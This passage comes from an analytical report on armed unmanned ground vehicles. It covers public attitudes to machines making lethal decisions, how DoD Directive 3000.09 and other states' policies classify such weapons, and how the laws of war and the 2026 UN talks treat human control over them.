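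The gap is larger for parole than for the drone strike, though the comparison is rough because these were separate studies with different descriptions. The difference suggests that people object to machines making grave decisions about human beings, whether or not those decisions are about killing. A UGV that chose which of two wounded soldiers to bring back first might meet the same objection.

Bigman and Gray attribute the aversion partly to the computer's apparent lack of a mind. In the drone study, participants rated the computer's capacity for feeling at 1.16 out of 5 and the colonel's at 3.28, and ratings of thinking and feeling statistically accounted for much of the difference in permissibility. However, when the medical computer spoke in an emotional voice and described itself as having feelings, its rating for feeling rose from 1.14 to 1.95, but the permissibility of its decision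 barely changed, from 2.29 to 2.43.

People may also expect a machine to weigh lives too coldly. In four studies with 2,604 participants, Myers and Everett (*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*) found that people expected AI moral advisers to be more utilitarian, meaning more willing to accept harm to some people for a greater overall benefit. Participants also distrusted utilitarian advisers. A UGV deciding whether to fire at a gunman with a bystander beside him would face this kind of choice.

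Bigman and Gray did not compare moral decisions with trivial ones in these experiments, and they acknowledge that people may dislike machines making decisions in many areas. Their results therefore can't show that aversion grows as tasks become more moral or more difficult. *Algorithmic Aversion?* cites contrary evidence from a 2021 paper by Bogert, Schecter and Watson, who found that people relied more on algorithms than on social influence as a task became more difficult.

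The two findings can both be true, because relying on a machine's answer is different from letting it decide. When Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should decide about the risky surgery, 64 chose a doctor advised by the computer, 32 chose the doctor alone and four chose the computer alone. Soldiers might likewise want more help from software as tasks get harder, while becoming less willing to let it act alone.

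### Whether the resistance is a bias

Woods (2022) argues that people tolerate enormous risks from one another but almost none from machines, and that they often prefer a worse human to a better robot, including in the military. If so, keeping UGVs out of hard tasks could lead to more deaths, because tired and frightened soldiers sometimes shoot the wrong people and a machine might do better. *Algorithmic Aversion?* sets out the argument that a machine could hold fire when unsure, because it has no life of its own to protect, and could process information from many sensors without fear or anger.

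One result from Bigman and Gray supports Woods's view. When a doctor and a computer had both succeeded in 75% of their decisions, 7% of people chose the computer. When the computer's success rate was 95% and the doctor's was 75%, 72% chose the computer. Most people therefore accepted the machine once they saw a clear advantage, although 28% still preferred a doctor who failed five times as often.

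In another version of the study, people rated either a doctor or a computer, without choosing between them, after reading that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average. They found a computer with a 95% success rate no more acceptable than one with a 75% rate. The same was true of doctors, so this isn't strong evidence of bias against computers. People seem to have given the success rate little weight when they weren't choosing between two options. An army that wants a fair judgement of a UGV should therefore publish the UGV's results beside those of soldiers doing the same task.

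Resistance is a bias, as Woods argues, only if the machine does the job at least as well as a human, and armies have published little evidence that armed UGVs do so in complex tasks. DARPA's trial at Fort Knox produced no public figures for hits or misses. Patriot air-defence systems, which are older automated weapons, have misidentified friendly aircraft as enemy missiles, and this gives some reason for caution. Soldiers' mistakes don't prove that a machine should decide alone. A frightened soldier might do better with software that points out a civilian in the doorway, the kind of arrangement most people chose for the surgery.

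Until armies publish comparisons of the mistakes UGVs and soldiers make in the same streets, it is reasonable to keep people in charge of hard tasks. If a UGV repeatedly made fewer mistakes, anyone who still objected to giving it those tasks would need a reason other than accuracy.

### Which explanations the evidence supports best

The best-supported explanation is that people believe machines make more mistakes. When researchers changed the stated risk of error, people's choices changed too, and Rosendorf and colleagues found similar reactions in four countries. But nobody has shown that people work out how small errors add up over a long task. They may just assume that machines are bad at hard tasks.

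There is also good evidence that people object to machines killing or making other grave decisions about people. This objection appears in large samples and across several kinds of decision, and some people keep it even when the machine has the better record. It better explains why people refuse to give machines certain tasks than why acceptance falls gradually as tasks get harder. The need for judgements that nobody can specify explains the gradual fall more naturally. This explanation fits what the Estonian officers and the Japanese fire-service staff said, although that evidence comes from small groups explaining their own opinions.

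Unfamiliarity remains a plausible explanation, but it has been poorly tested. Responsibility has the weakest support as a cause of public attitudes. It can still be a good reason to require a human decision, because the case for having someone answer for a death doesn't depend on whether survey respondents think of it.

These differences matter to an army deciding where to test a UGV. Good results from unarmed searches of damaged buildings could persuade many people to let it do more of that work alone. Equally good results from a machine that chooses whom to shoot would probably persuade fewer, and some people would reject such a machine however well it performed.

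## Classifying the vehicle under national weapons policy

An official classifying an armed UGV under American policy first considers who selects its targets. In surveys, soldiers and civilians mostly raised other concerns, such as how hard the job was, how often the machine would make mistakes and whether it might kill someone. These concerns can affect whether the Pentagon approves a weapon but have much less influence on its category.

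### Which version applies

The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from November 2012. Officials must now use the version that took effect on 25 January 2023, *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 5 June, gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. The Pentagon had still not published a new text by the end of September, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian report based on The Washington Post's coverage. Anyone classifying a vehicle in December 2026 should check for a new version before relying on the old one.

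The memorandum gives some idea of what might change. It calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for AI that people can control. It defines control as being able to monitor a system and take corrective action, a definition that a person on the loop could satisfy. US Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, and doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks.

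The memorandum also orders a review of the directive every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the directive has never had a fixed revision cycle before. An unchanged UGV could now be classified differently from one year to the next.

### Semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous

A person selects every target, or specific group of targets, for a semi-autonomous weapon system. The Department of Defense allows the system's software to find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and guide the missile. The "Wingman" concept, in which software drafts a fire command and the section leader approves or rejects it, would therefore be semi-autonomous.

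An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without an operator. The 2012 definition referred to a "human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. The 2023 version uses only "an operator" but defines an operator as a person, so the change makes no practical difference.

Operator-supervised weapons are autonomous weapons that let a person step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Under the directive, a gun whose software selects the targets is autonomous, not semi-autonomous, even if a soldier watches it closely.

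The definition of a specific target group prevents an easy way to avoid these rules, because it includes a particular formation of enemy tanks but excludes a model of tank. An operator who orders a UGV to attack the three tanks behind a barn has selected the targets, while one who orders it to attack any T-72 it finds has left the selection to the software.

### No requirement for a human in the loop

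American policy doesn't require a person to approve every shot. War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, notes that Pentagon officials, think tanks and world leaders often mistakenly say it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made the same point about the 2012 version of the policy. The phrase "human in the loop" appears in neither that version nor the 2023 one.

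The directive also does not ban autonomous weapons. When the revised version came out, Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

Designers must build each weapon so that the people commanding and operating it can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about force. The Department of Defense applies this standard to both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons but does not define "appropriate". It does say that, to support human judgment, operators should have controls they can readily understand, feedback on what the system is doing, and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. A weapon that can't finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must stop or get more input from the operator.

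People can exercise this judgement well before the weapon fires. Officials reviewing a design check whether it allows for human judgement in both the planning and the use of the weapon. For example, a commander might study an empty valley, confirm that only enemy armour can reach it, and send a UGV to attack any tank that enters over the next six hours. The commander has made a judgement about the use of force, although nobody will approve the individual shots. The reviewers decide whether that judgement is enough.

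Much of the confusion arises because officials describe what the Pentagon does now and listeners take it for a rule. In June 2026 a Pentagon official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI did not select or strike targets autonomously. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reported the statement and described a new targeting doctrine approved that April. The doctrine's drafters envisaged AI starting actions while people monitor it, and thought the speed of future war might require "completely autonomous systems". Moving to such systems would change American practice but would not require changing the directive's standard of human judgement.

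### The senior review

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

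At the design stage, these officials check whether the weapon's way of choosing and attacking targets accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. They also want plans for realistic tests and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they need a completed legal review and look for evidence that the weapon worked in tests that included possible enemy countermeasures, that its operators can understand it, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

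Approval covers only what the officials reviewed. The weapon needs a new review if an army later changes its software, mission, targets or surroundings enough to take it outside that approval. A UGV approved to fire on vehicles in open desert could need another review before doing the same in a town.

Some work can go ahead before either approval, because formal development begins only after the early design stages and the definition of fielding excludes tests, exercises and experiments. A prototype with an autonomous gun could therefore take part in an exercise like the one at Fort Knox without having passed the fielding review.

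A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes also needs the review. The "Hunter-Killer" ambush team, whose supervisor might or might not have to approve the attack, would need it even if commanders planned to approve every ambush. AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), an online copy of the policy, also prohibits combatant commanders from letting anyone use or modify a weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemptions without senior approval. Commanders therefore couldn't switch a semi-autonomous gun to selecting its own targets in the field without that approval.

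The 2012 version barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle from choosing new targets after losing contact with its operator. The 2023 version drops that sentence, but its definitions have much the same effect. A gun designed to start picking its own targets when the enemy jams its radio link has an autonomous mode, so it needs the review unless an exemption applies.

### Defending an unmanned vehicle

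The Department of Defense exempts four kinds of weapon from senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or vehicles with people aboard, against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for ordinary defences. They may select only materiel, meaning military equipment, as targets.
- Operator-supervised weapons that select materiel targets to defend deployed vehicles or vessels that are remotely piloted or autonomous.
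- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, which would probably include jamming a drone's radio.

The exemption for defending unmanned vehicles, which matters most for armed UGVs, is new. The 2012 version exempted automated defence of crewed platforms and occupied bases, but not of unmanned vehicles.

This makes practical sense because an attack drone can cross the last few hundred metres to its target in seconds, which may be too little time for a distant soldier to approve a shot. The turret would also be destroying one machine to protect another. The turret on the pickup truck at Fort Bragg could qualify if a person was able to stop it, but the published account doesn't make clear whether anyone could.

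But the wording of the exemption for unmanned vehicles covers much more than drones. It omits the limits on the exemption for occupied bases and crewed vehicles, which allows only local defence against time-critical or saturation attacks. A UGV could arguably fire on a distant armoured vehicle that had not yet attacked, on the grounds that it soon might. The further forward an army sends a UGV, the more enemy equipment threatens it, and the more shooting could count as self-defence.

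The restriction to materiel doesn't necessarily protect people either. A crewed tank is military equipment, and the exemption isn't limited to unoccupied targets, so a gun exempt from review by the Pentagon's top officials could still kill the crew. A careful programme manager would restrict the gun to drones and other unoccupied machines, and submit anything broader for review.

Read literally, the exemption also leaves out infantry walking beside a UGV. It can cover a turret that shoots down drones attacking the UGV itself, or one that defends a crewed vehicle or an occupied base, but it does not mention troops on foot. A turret intended to protect them would therefore need senior review, even though the same turret would not if it protected only the UGV. A programme might argue that any drone close enough to threaten the squad also threatens the UGV, but it would be better to settle this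 in writing.

Exempt weapons still have to meet the standard of human judgement, pass realistic tests and go through legal review. Officials must also document why a weapon is exempt. A Pentagon working group can advise them on whether a weapon needs the senior review, but only when they ask.

### Five questions in order

An unarmed UGV falls outside the directive altogether. For an armed one, an official could work through the following questions.

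1. Who selects the target? If software can do so in any mode, the weapon is autonomous, and the official can go straight to whether a person can stop it.
2. Did the operator select an individual target or a specific group? If so, the weapon is semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review. If the operator only described a type of target, software is making the selection and the weapon is autonomous.
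3. Can a person stop the attack before it does unacceptable damage? If so, the weapon is operator-supervised and may qualify for one of the defensive exemptions. If not, the only exemption left is for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel.
4. What is the target, and why is the weapon firing? Supervised defence against equipment may be exempt. Using lethal force against people always needs the review when software selects them.
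5. Is a waiver possible? In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review if one of the senior officials involved requests it. The weapon stays in the same category.

The answers for the tracked UGV in the village are below, followed by versions of its tasks with something changed.

| Task | Who selects the target | Category of weapon | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
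| (a) Carry ammunition, gun locked | Nobody, the gun can't fire | Semi-autonomous, if it has no autonomous mode | No |
| (b) Watch a sector and report | A soldier, if anyone fires | Semi-autonomous | No |
| (c) Fire on a target a soldier has designated | A soldier | Semi-autonomous | No |
| (d) Search a building, soldier decides every shot | A soldier | Semi-autonomous at most | No |
| (b) changed: fire on any person in a marked zone, soldier can stop it | Software | Operator-supervised | Yes |
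| (b) changed: shoot drones attacking the UGV, soldier can stop it | Software | Operator-supervised | No, exempt |
| (b) changed: jam drones, nobody supervising | Software | Autonomous | Probably exempt |
| (c) changed: hunt for any tank of one model | Software | Autonomous | Yes |
| (d) changed: shoot anyone who appears to be armed | Software | Autonomous | Yes |

All four original tasks get the same result, although their mission complexity ranges from 2 to 8. Supporting the search of a building that may contain civilians needs no more senior review than following a squad with ammunition, because in both cases a soldier would select any target.

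Telling the UGV to fire on any person in a marked zone changes its category. Marking the zone doesn't select a specific target group, because such a group has to be a particular set of potential targets, and the operator can't have selected people who haven't arrived yet. Adding a soldier with a stop button makes the weapon operator-supervised, but it still needs review because its targets are people rather than materiel.

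The order is also very simple for the software to carry out, because it only has to detect people, not identify them. A design meant to spare civilians would need software that can do a much harder task, but the vehicle would be in the same category.

Infantry officer Matejka's proposal for an armed UGV that returns sniper fire without waiting for approval would also need senior review because the software would choose a person to shoot, even though Matejka described this as "limited autonomy". The Finnish researchers' plan to let an AI attack without permission only in certain areas would give the weapon an autonomous mode, so it would need review unless an exemption applied.

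### Policy and public opinion draw different lines

The directive's categories can differ greatly from the ones people seem to use, and a simple task can get more scrutiny from senior officials than a complex one. Two of the tasks proposed earlier for a survey show this. Firing on any tank that enters a fenced, empty field is a simple lethal task, but software would select the tanks, so the weapon needs senior review unless it is defending the UGV under supervision. Finding and shooting gunmen in a damaged building is a complex lethal task, but the weapon is exempt from that review if a soldier selects each gunman on a screen.

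It may be reasonable to classify a vehicle by who selects its targets rather than by how complex its task is. A soldier watching the screen may recognise a frightened resident whom software would classify as a gunman. In an empty field where software selects the targets, nobody would be there to notice if it misclassified a tractor as a tank. Selection is also easier to establish than complexity. Two raters can disagree by several points about how complex a building search is, but they should usually agree on who selected the person in the doorway as a target.

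Some respondents also seem to care about target selection. Among the Australian cadets, refusals rose most when the robot began deciding how to use force. If that change caused the rise, the cadets drew their line close to the Pentagon's, but the description of the robot changed in several ways at once, so the cause is uncertain.

Complexity and lethality affect the American process in other ways. Moving an approved weapon into a more difficult environment can require a new review, and reviewers must consider risks to bystanders. The exemptions also differ between people and equipment, and between jamming and gunfire. Approval should therefore be harder to get for an autonomous weapon meant for a crowded street than for one meant for open desert.

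The larger weakness is that semi-autonomous weapons skip the senior review even when their software does most of the analysis. Under the definition, an operator who taps "yes" on a cropped image has selected the target, no matter what the software cropped out.

Analysts disagree about how much to change the Pentagon's definitions of autonomous weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing ones. CSIS would treat the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system. The review would then cover software at a command post that picks targets for a UGV, even though the software is separate from the vehicle. This approach would suit armed ground robots well, since detecting, deciding and shooting may all happen on different machines, but it would also make the review much larger.

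### Britain, France and the Netherlands

American categories don't transfer neatly to other countries. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international forums have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. In the United States, a gun-armed UGV that selects its own targets while a soldier watches and can stop it is an autonomous weapon, which the Pentagon can approve.

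In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the British Ministry of Defence requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This could mean supervision in real time, or limits that people set on the weapon before its use. The soldier watching the UGV might be enough in a fenced field but not in a village. The British rule fits the surveys better than the American categories do, because the human role can grow with the difficulty of the setting. But it doesn't give designers a list of questions that leads to a definite answer.

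France rejects fully autonomous lethal weapons but permits lethal weapons with some autonomy. In a 2021 opinion, the armed forces ministry's ethics committee described fully autonomous weapons as able to change their own rules of operation beyond a set framework and to make decisions without any assessment by military command. The supervised UGV would normally be permitted, as long as commanders set its task and limits and it couldn't rewrite them. France therefore rejects a much narrower class of weapons than the Pentagon calls autonomous.

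The Netherlands put more weight on whether people can stop the attack. In a 2017 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the Dutch government defined an autonomous weapon as one that, after a human decides to deploy it, selects and engages targets matching preset criteria in an attack that people can't stop once it has begun. The supervised UGV would fall outside that definition. Dutch and American officials could therefore disagree about whether the same vehicle was autonomous even if they agreed on how it worked.

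### NATO's principles

NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Members are supposed to use AI with appropriate judgement and care, keep people clearly responsible, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The Pentagon's five principles, which the directive applies to AI in weapons, are very similar.

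The NATO principles cover all military AI, from maintenance software to missiles, and don't sort weapons into categories. Two allied UGVs could both comply even if only one needed a soldier's approval for each shot. A multinational brigade would have to settle the difference in its orders, or a vehicle might break the local rule when it crossed from one country's sector into another's.

### China and Russia

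China's 2022 working paper for the UN talks divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable types. It lists five characteristics of unacceptable weapons: they are lethal, they operate without human control throughout their task, nobody can stop them, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn in ways that go beyond what people expect. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous but must stay under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time.

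If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable, very few weapons will qualify. The supervised UGV would not, because the soldier can stop it. Even a gun that nobody could stop might not qualify if it aimed only at tanks and never learned. An army could support a ban worded this way and still field most of the autonomous weapons it wanted.

Russia's papers for the same talks define a lethal autonomous weapon as a fully autonomous unmanned system, other than a munition, that carries out combat and support missions without any operator involvement. The Russian government accepts that people should control such machines, but it wants each state to decide how and considers existing international law sufficient. It lists possible forms of control, including limits on targets, time and area, and allowing an operator to intervene. The supervised UGV falls outside the Russian definition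 because an operator is involved. A UGV whose operator only chose the area and then left might also fall outside it, depending on what counts as involvement.

These documents state the positions governments are prepared to defend in negotiations. They are weak evidence of how Chinese or Russian units set up their vehicles, because neither paper contains a review process or a way to check compliance.

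### Whether flexible wording works

The case for flexible wording is strong for ground vehicles, because no single fixed rule would suit every use. A requirement for a person to approve every shot would rule out a turret that has two seconds to hit an incoming drone, yet it would allow a tired operator to approve forty images in a row without looking closely. The word "appropriate" lets officials require more human control over a gun in a village than over a drone-killing turret in a desert, and it doesn't go out of date when the software improves.

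The objection to the policy is that nobody outside the Pentagon can tell what its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the waiver for urgent military need as a significant loophole. An army is most likely to want an untested weapon during a war, when officials can also most easily call the need urgent.

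The review's record does little to settle the argument. Human Rights Watch quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019, seven years after the policy began, that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. The review may have discouraged people from proposing autonomous weapons, or programmes may have kept their weapons within the exemptions. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the Pentagon has since disclosed little about how it applies the policy or to which weapons.

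A clearer review process can also encourage companies to build autonomous weapons, because they know what evidence officials want. The 2023 revision added a full-page flow chart for deciding which weapons need review, and experts read the result as a green light for robotic weapons, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023).

A report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog, gives some reason to doubt that general principles are enough. The GAO surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including weapons and decision-making tools. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's tenets for responsible AI, and three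 didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

Ten projects can't represent 300, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The tenets also come from a separate memo, which is less binding than the directive. But the directive depends on the same kind of work, including monitoring a weapon after fielding. An official who doesn't know whether this work will be done can't be very confident in the result.

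The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed keeping the flexible phrase and adding minimum requirements. Its draft defence bill, approved in June 2026, would require covered systems to allow human supervision, provide a way to intervene or end an attack, and keep records of how they selected targets. It would also put the review process into law and set up a database of failures and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association. A gun that nobody could stop would then be hard to justify, whatever its target. The bill still wouldn't require a person to approve each shot, so a supervised gun that selected people as targets could remain lawful.

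These minimum requirements seem better than the bare phrase or a rigid rule, because a tester can check whether a stop button works and whether the records exist. They will soon matter for many more vehicles, since the US Army ordered faster work on autonomous combat vehicles and breaching systems on 1 October 2026, with fielding by fiscal year 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

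## Checking the human role against the laws of war and the UN talks

A UGV that has passed every national review can still fire an unlawful shot. Reviewers approve a weapon for a range of expected uses, while the laws of war (international humanitarian law) apply to each attack. These laws apply to autonomous weapons as they do to rifles, even though they don't mention autonomous weapons.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) is a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) on how the laws of war apply to these weapons. The ICRC has a mandate to promote those laws, but it also wants a new treaty, so the paper mixes rules that already bind armies with rules the ICRC would like to add. Existing law places the duties on people. Software can measure and sort, but a person has to judge whether an attack is lawful.

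### What an armed UGV would have to recognise

The principle of distinction allows attacks on fighters and military objectives but forbids attacks on civilians, except while they are taking a direct part in the fighting. A uniform or a rifle in a doorway is a fairly easy clue, but a person's status can also depend on their purpose. In one of the ICRC's examples, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base for personal gain keeps their protection, while one who steals them to help the enemy loses it for as long as they are doing so, although a camera would record the same theft in both cases. A commander can rarely make this judgement in advance, because the person hasn't appeared yet.

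Objects are easier. A tank is a military objective by nature, so a commander can usually decide beforehand that enemy tanks are lawful targets. But a civilian bus carrying troops is a military objective only while the enemy is using it that way, so someone has to check at the time. The ICRC warns that a weapon set to attack the utility trucks enemy soldiers use could easily hit similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

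Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Before firing at a gunman in a house, a UGV would need to detect who else was inside, which may not be possible with its sensors from the street. It would also need to estimate the gunman's importance to the battle, which could change within minutes if the enemy began to withdraw. A commander can decide beforehand that an attack would be proportionate only by confidently ruling out harm to civilians, or by knowing that it would stay small compared with the advantage throughout the mission.

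Armies must also take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. Commanders can take some of these in advance, such as choosing the ammunition or warning residents, but they must also do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack if the target turns out to be protected. The ICRC concludes that advance instructions alone are not enough, which is a serious problem for any weapon that nobody can stop.

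The law also protects fighters who are out of the fight because they are wounded, sick, unconscious or surrendering. On a thermal camera, an unconscious soldier and one lying in ambush may both appear as warm shapes on the ground. A wounded soldier may crawl towards the enemy to get medical care, which could look like an advance. Whether a soldier is out of the fight can be judged only on the spot.

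### A soldier raises their hands

Suppose an armed UGV turns a corner in a trench and faces an enemy soldier 20 metres away. The soldier is holding a rifle and is a lawful target. Two seconds later the soldier puts the rifle down and raises both hands. From then on the law protects the soldier, unless they attack or try to escape.

The ICRC points out that, in sensor data, this movement could look like a soldier preparing to shoulder a weapon. There is also no agreed sign of surrender that engineers could program. France and Belgium are among the states that treat a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to negotiate. Georgia Haines, a Red Cross legal adviser quoted in WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), doubts that current technology can understand such signals in context as a person can.

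What happens next depends on the operator's role and on whether the operator is paying attention.

| Operator's role | Operator is watching | Operator is busy | Radio link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Sees the raised hands and refuses the shot | No approval, so no shot | No approval, so no shot |
| On the loop | Can stop the gun, if there is time | Gun fires unless the software recognises the surrender | The same, unless designers made the gun lock when the link fails |
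| Out of the loop | Can't step in, so everything depends on the software | The same | The same |

Keeping a person in the loop protects the targeted soldier best, because the weapon does not fire unless the operator approves. But this can still fail if the operator is judging an old picture. A soldier shown holding a rifle in a still image may have surrendered since it was taken. The operator therefore needs live video and a way to cancel the shot until the gun fires.

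An operator on the loop has to stop the gun before it fires, and delays can make that impossible. Suppose a soldier raises their hands to surrender. The video takes half a second to reach the operator, who needs a second and a half to notice the raised hands and press stop, and the command takes another half second to travel back. The command therefore arrives 2.5 seconds after the soldier starts to surrender. If the software fires after two seconds, the command is too late, even though the operator made no mistake.

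If no human had been in or on the loop, the commander who activated the gun would have had to know beforehand that nobody would surrender, or that the software would recognise a surrender. It's hard to see how anyone could know either about an occupied trench. The ICRC adds that using large numbers of weapons that can't recognise when people are surrendering or wounded could violate the ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors.

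A UGV has no life to protect, so an army could program it not to fire on anyone who isn't shooting. This works less well when the UGV is protecting troops nearby, or when an enemy fakes a surrender to get close. Someone would still have to take custody of anyone who surrendered, as Ukrainian forces have had to do after surrenders to robots.

### Whether control can come before the shot

Governments disagree about when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins. The ICRC holds that every strike is an attack that starts when a person activates the weapon. Before activating it, that person must therefore consider everything that might trigger a strike anywhere in the area while the weapon is active, and allow for changes they can reasonably foresee. In the ICRC's view, a commander who can't predict what the weapon will do is attacking without knowing what it will hit.

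Meaningful human control is the requirement that people have enough information, time and power over a weapon to be responsible for its effects. The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons and isn't in the Geneva Conventions, but its parts correspond to duties in the Conventions, which give it a legal basis. People need information to tell soldiers from civilians and to weigh the harm of an attack, and they need time and power to call the attack off.

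The main dispute is whether a person can exercise this control entirely in advance. The chair of the UN talks asked delegates whether the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" covers control exercised before a weapon selects its target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. If it does, a commander who has studied an empty valley could be in control of a UGV that attacks tanks there for the next six hours. A stricter reading would require someone to watch during the attacks.

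Human control exercised in advance seems defensible when the important facts are unlikely to change. A vehicle correctly identified as a tank will still be one six hours later, although its crew may have surrendered by then. A soldier in a trench can become a protected person, for example by surrendering, before the gun has finished aiming.

### The Red Cross limits and simple tasks

In an updated version of its paper, the ICRC (2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and a ban on those designed or used to target people directly. All other autonomous weapons would face limits, each of which removes something that makes a task complex.

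| Limit | What it removes from the task | Example for an armed UGV |
|---|---|---|
| Targets that are military by nature | Working out how the enemy is using an object | Tanks only, no pickup trucks |
| Short duration | Time for the situation to change | The gun locks after two hours |
| Small area | Ground the commander hasn't checked | One fenced field |
| Small scale | The chance to repeat a mistake | The gun stops after three engagements |
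| No civilians or civilian objects present | Most of the weighing of civilian harm | An empty valley, never a village |
| Supervision and a way to step in | The need for software to notice every surprise | A soldier with live video and a stop button |

The examples are illustrative, since the ICRC doesn't set numbers, but the value of a time limit can be calculated. If there is a 1% chance each hour that a civilian vehicle will enter the field, and the hours are independent, the chance of at least one entering is about 6% over six hours (1 − 0.99⁶) and 52% over three days (1 − 0.99⁷²). The commander's original judgement would be much less reliable by the third day, even though the software's job would be the same.

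These limits resemble current practice. Militaries already use automated guns on ships and active protection systems on vehicles, mostly against incoming missiles and other projectiles. The ICRC notes that almost all autonomous weapons in use have a human supervisor and that many stay in one place. An armed UGV that roamed a town and chose its own targets would depart from most of these practices.

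Keeping tasks simple in this sense means keeping the legal judgement simple, not the software's task. A buried landmine only has to detect weight, which is about the simplest technical task of any weapon, but nobody can know in advance whether a soldier or a child will step on it. Likewise, if a UGV is set to fire on any person in a marked zone, nobody can know in advance whether that person will be a soldier or a child.

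The ICRC's legal argument against letting autonomous weapons target people is largely that people in war behave in too many ways for a preset target profile to cover. Its paper leaves ethics out. The ban it proposes would still allow a UGV to attack a crewed tank, which could kill everyone inside, because the software would be looking for a vehicle. Many members of the public object to machines making grave decisions about people at all, and that objection would apply to attacking the tank too.

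These limits would have a drawback for armies. They would rule out autonomous fire in towns, where armies want armed robots partly so that soldiers don't have to go round corners first. A UGV could still drive, scout and aim there, but a person would have to choose each target. The ICRC accepts that some of its proposals go beyond existing law, so an army that ignored the limit on target types, for example, wouldn't automatically be breaking the law.

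### What the UN draft says about human control

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts worked on draft terms for a possible future agreement.

The December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) was close to the Red Cross limits. Under this draft, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. They should also make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time or that it can disable itself, and that it can't significantly change its mission without human intervention. A person should assess the legal obligations. The draft generally used "should" for these measures and "prohibited" for weapons that can't comply with existing law.

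Some of this was no longer in the draft by the summer. In August, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) objected that the draft no longer limited targets to those that are military by nature and did not ban targeting people.

The group adopted its final text by consensus on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text affirms the need for human control and judgement, but that Russia, the United States and others had weakened it, with ethics, predictability and reliability among the references removed. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but governments made similar complaints. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, records Panama regretting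 that the text lacked measures on applying human control in practice. Italy's delegate said that people could exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly", which suggests that the text leaves room for control exercised in advance.

The group also agreed to describe lethal autonomous weapons by what they are capable of, regardless of what their designers intended, so a UGV's gun with an autonomous mode could count even if commanders kept that mode off. In another United Nations transcript, the chair's account of who has selected a group of targets nearly matches the Pentagon's directive.

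Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new obligations and doesn't require constant direct human control. Türkiye could therefore find a UGV acceptable under the same text even if Austria considers it inadequately controlled.

### The November 2026 review conference

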